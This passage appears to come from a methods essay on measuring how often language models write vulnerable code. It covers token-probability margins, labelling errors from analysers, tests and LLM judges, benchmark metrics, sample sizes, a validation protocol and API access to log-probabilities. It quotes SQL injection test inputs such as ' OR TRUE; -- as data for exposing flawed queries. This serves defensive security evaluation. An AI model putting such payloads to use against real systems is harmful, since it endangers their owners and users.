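Many experiments also use top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.2 and a p of 0.95 in *From Model to Breach*. If the safe token, with probability 0.5, and the unsafe token, with probability 0.2, were the only candidates, that temperature would give the safe token 99% of the probability. Top-p would then remove the unsafe token, reducing its rate from 1% to zero.

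### Labels from analysers, tests and judges

The measured vulnerability rate is itself an estimate, and its error depends on the measurement method. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) survey earlier studies and report that most relied mainly on static analysis. To detect injection, a static analyser like CodeQL usually traces data from an untrusted source, such as a web request, to a sensitive call. The function `find_orders` receives the customer's name as an ordinary argument, so an analyser run on this function alone may find no untrusted source and give no warning.

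Executable tests miss different vulnerabilities. The input `' OR TRUE; --` exposes the vulnerable version of `find_orders`, which puts the value between apostrophes. If a program joins an order number to `WHERE id = ` without apostrophes, the same input only causes a syntax error, and a test that checks for leaked rows would pass the program as safe. The input `1 OR TRUE` would expose the vulnerability.

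*SALLM* (Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues, 2024) used both CodeQL and tests to check the same programs. At temperature 0, CodeQL found no vulnerability in 52% of GPT-4's programs, but the tests marked only 17% as secure and 53% as vulnerable, leaving 30% in neither group. Some of those programs probably didn't run, and an analyser can easily find nothing wrong with a program that doesn't work. The models are now old, but a researcher testing a margin today still has to decide what to do with broken programs.

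A language model can also judge whether the generated code is vulnerable. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for 58 types of cryptographic flaw in Python programs, then checked 210 of its judgements by hand. GPT-4o was right 85.65% of the time. It found 85.32% of the flaws, and 86.92% of its findings were correct. If these figures count each program once as vulnerable or safe, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 14% of safe programs. For a model whose true vulnerability rate was 2%, such a judge would report a rate of about 15%.

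Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's errors mainly affect absolute rates, not comparisons between models, because the same judge scores every model's code. This holds only if the judge makes similar errors on each model's code, and they acknowledge that the judge, GPT-4o, may share blind spots with other GPT models.

Errors like these also limit the AUROC a margin can reach. Suppose a margin separated vulnerable programs from safe ones perfectly, but the test labels came from a judge that caught 85% of vulnerable programs and flagged 14% of safe ones. If the judge's errors were unrelated to the margin, the measured AUROC would be about 0.86 when half the programs were vulnerable and only 0.69 when a tenth were. A low AUROC on a rare flaw may therefore be due more to labeling errors than to a weak margin.

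Errors that correlate with the margin can inflate the result instead. If a judge flagged every plus sign near a query and the token list put the plus sign in the unsafe set, their results would match closely, but both would be wrong about a program that only uses the plus sign to join a permitted table name to the query.

### Benchmarks and prompt wording

CIPHER also shows how much a vulnerability rate depends on what counts as vulnerable. Each of its 150 tasks has a version that encourages a mistake, a neutral version and a version that asks for secure code. Over all three versions, the rate ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all seven models, the rate was 76.9% when the prompt encouraged a mistake and only slightly lower, 71.7%, when it asked for secure code. For GPT-5.1 Codex, the rate was higher when the prompt asked for secure code.

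The rates are so high partly because one flaw of any type makes a program vulnerable. If a program had to pass ten independent checks and failed each one 10% of the time, about 65% of programs would have at least one flaw. A margin between the tokens for two encryption modes can't predict that overall rate, so the researcher should compare the margin with the share of programs that use the wrong mode.

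Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Vallez and colleagues took 17 Python tasks, wrote each as an English instruction, added ten rewordings and sampled 25 programs for every version. One task was a web page that greets a visitor by name, using a template from the Jinja2 library. All 25 of CodeLlama 34B's programs were open to cross-site scripting with one wording, but none were with another that asked for the same thing. The vulnerable programs created a Jinja environment without turning on automatic escaping, while the safe ones called a function from the Flask web library that escapes input by default.

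Rewordings are useful for testing a margin because the task stays the same while the vulnerability rate changes. A margin that depended only on the task would predict the same rate for both wordings.

The effect of removing words from prompts is harder to interpret. *The Language of Security* deleted one grammatical unit at a time from 150 task descriptions, which gave 4,320 variants. For Python programs by Qwen 2.5, the vulnerability rate was 40.7% with the original prompts and 45.5% with the variants. (The paper's text says the variants had the lower rate for Python, but its table shows a higher rate for all three models.) The rate was 100% when the deleted unit was in the sixth sentence of a prompt.

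These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the deletions. Only long prompts have a sixth sentence, so the 100% may come from a few tasks that were already difficult. Long prompts also produce more variants, so they count for more in the overall average, which could explain the rise to 45.5% even if the deletions had no effect. Comparing each variant with its original would show whether they did.

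### Secure@k and Prompt Exposure

Some benchmarks turn the vulnerability rate into a different score. Siddiq and colleagues defined two in *SALLM* for a developer who looks at k suggestions. Vulnerable@k is the chance that at least one of the k programs is vulnerable, and secure@k is the chance that none has a detected vulnerability. If a researcher samples n programs for a prompt and finds v vulnerable, the estimate for that prompt is

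```
vulnerable@k = 1 − C(n − v, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With one vulnerable program among ten, vulnerable@1 is 10% and vulnerable@5 is 50%. The benchmark then averages over prompts, which can separate models with equal vulnerability rates. A model that writes vulnerable code 20% of the time on every prompt has a vulnerable@5 of 67%. One that always writes it on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest has a vulnerable@5 of 20%.

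Prompt Exposure, from Vallez and colleagues, also takes account of how serious the flaw is and how likely developers are to use the prompt:

```
Prompt Exposure = log2( average over wordings of 2^severity × P × R )
```

If the result is negative, the score is zero. P is the share of valid programs that are vulnerable. R is between 0 and 1, and is higher for wordings that a reference language model scores as more natural. Severity is the average rating of recent vulnerabilities of the same kind on the industry's standard ten-point scale, and is 7.5 for SQL injection. Halving P for every wording lowers a positive score by one point, or to zero if it was below one.

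Accounting for severity can change how models rank. Of the seven models tested, CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable programs, at 32%, but the lowest overall exposure, because many of its flaws were cross-site scripting, the least severe type in the set. P is the better target for testing a margin, because severity and the naturalness of the prompt don't depend on which token the model prefers.

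Of the 21 SQL injection scores from seven models on three tasks, 17 were zero and the highest was 1.6. A zero doesn't rule out vulnerable programs, because the score stays at zero until P × R averages about 0.55%, so one vulnerable program among the 275 for a task would not register. But the rates must have been close to zero nearly everywhere, which leaves little variation for a margin to predict. A test for SQL injection needs a higher temperature and harder prompts, such as existing code that already builds queries by concatenation.

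### How many programs a test needs

Small samples give imprecise rates. The standard error of a rate p measured from n independent programs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For Dubovikov's 15 safe completions out of 18, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Rare flaws take far more samples to detect. If a model writes a vulnerable program 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A batch of 25 with no vulnerable programs is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

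Adding samples from the same prompt reduces the standard error of the average rate less than adding prompts does. Suppose the average rate is 30% and the standard deviation between prompts is 30 percentage points. If a researcher generates 450 programs by drawing 25 samples from each of 18 prompts, the standard error is 7.3 points. Drawing one sample from each of 450 prompts would reduce it to 2.2 points.

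Relating the margin to each prompt's own rate, however, requires several samples per prompt. Under the same assumptions, a prediction that matched every prompt's true rate would correlate at only 0.65 with rates measured from one sample per prompt, 0.83 with three and 0.97 with 25. Between five and 25 samples per prompt is a reasonable compromise, and the researcher should report the correlation a perfect prediction would have beside the margin's observed correlation.

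### A validation protocol

The following procedure would test whether a margin for SQL injection predicts the code a model writes.

1. Choose the token sets, the formula for combining them and the rule for recognising decision points on a separate group of tasks. Record them before generating any test programs.
2. Collect test tasks with a wide range of vulnerability rates, and write several wordings of each. Add tasks that format strings harmlessly, such as greetings and log messages, and tasks for weaknesses that played no part in choosing the tokens.
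3. Sample programs at temperature 1 without top-p. At every decision point a program reaches, save the log-probability of each listed token and the total probability of both sets.
4. Label the programs with attacks suited to each query, and run a static analyser as well. People who can't see the margins should check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.
5. Compare predicted with observed rates, and calculate the AUROC within each task.
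6. Calculate the same measures for simple baselines.
7. Repeat the sampling with the settings that developers use, and with a second model.

The third step takes the margins and the labels from the same programs, so the margins also cover ways of building a query, such as f-strings, that would be ruled out by a hand-written prompt that ends partway through the query.

A calibration curve shows the comparison in the fifth step. The researcher sorts the readings into groups by predicted unsafe share and finds how many programs in each group were vulnerable. These numbers are invented:

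| Average predicted unsafe share | Programs | Vulnerable | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| 30% | 400 | 164 | 41% |
| 70% | 300 | 198 | 66% |
| 96% | 300 | 243 | 81% |

This margin ranks the groups correctly, but its predictions are too extreme at both ends. Ambiguous tokens such as `%s` or errors in the labels could cause this. The researcher could fit a correction on the tasks from the first step and check it on the test tasks. If the observed share were about 35% in every group, no correction would help.

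The within-task AUROC compares each vulnerable program only with safe programs for the same task. A task with 8 vulnerable and 12 safe programs gives 96 pairs. Tasks whose programs are all safe or all vulnerable give none, so the results should include how many tasks were excluded for this reason. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because programs for the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

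A margin can score well just by tracking something simpler, so it should be compared with baselines. In SPLASH, the category of weakness alone predicted insecure programs with an AUROC of 0.77, so a margin that scored 0.75 on the same mixture would have shown no clear benefit. On a test limited to SQL injection, the equivalent baseline is the programming language and the database library. Program length is another useful baseline. The most demanding one is the vulnerability rate in a few extra samples. A margin is only worth using if it predicts better than, say, five labelled programs or takes much less work.

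The harmless tasks check for false alarms. A greeting built with `format` contains tokens from the unsafe set but no query, so the rule for decision points should skip it. If the rule often selects code like this, the margin will indicate a leaning towards SQL injection in programs that don't use a database. The additional weaknesses test whether a token list works for weaknesses other than the one it was made for. A list made for SQL injection might work for command injection, where programs also join strings, but should fail for a missing bounds check.

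### Access to log-probabilities

Anyone can run this protocol on an open model, but the strongest commercial models give researchers less access than some of their predecessors did. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, so a researcher can't read its margins or compare the programs it writes at different temperatures. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

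For other models, access to log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much text the model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameters for log-probabilities and temperature unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which suggests that they still return log-probabilities with reasoning turned off.

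Google has also reduced access to log-probabilities. Its developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* includes code that prints the log-probability of each chosen token and its main alternatives. But when J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return log-probabilities, the reply was that the omission was intentional for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities, according to an undated article republished by O'Reilly.

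An interface that returns log-probabilities may still omit the ones needed to compute a margin. According to the same article, Google supplied them only for the 20 most likely tokens. If the apostrophe isn't among those 20 and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.01%, the apostrophe's probability is at most 0.01%. If the question mark has a probability of 90%, the pairwise margin is then at least 9.1. That bound is enough to show a strong leaning toward the question mark, but not to measure a change in that leaning.

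Many commercial interfaces also don't let developers write the beginning of the model's reply. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic allowed this until its Claude 4.6 models. Without this option, a researcher can't place the model at a chosen decision point and has to wait for the model to reach it, as in the third step of the protocol.

Reasoning complicates the measurement even with full access. If a model's reasoning already specifies a parameterised query, the model will give the question mark a probability near 100% when it writes the code. The margin then reflects that one sample of reasoning, and another sample might lead to a different query. Turning reasoning off avoids this, but the result may not apply to the same model with reasoning on. On an open model, a researcher can sample the reasoning many times, measure the margin after each sample and average the predicted unsafe shares.
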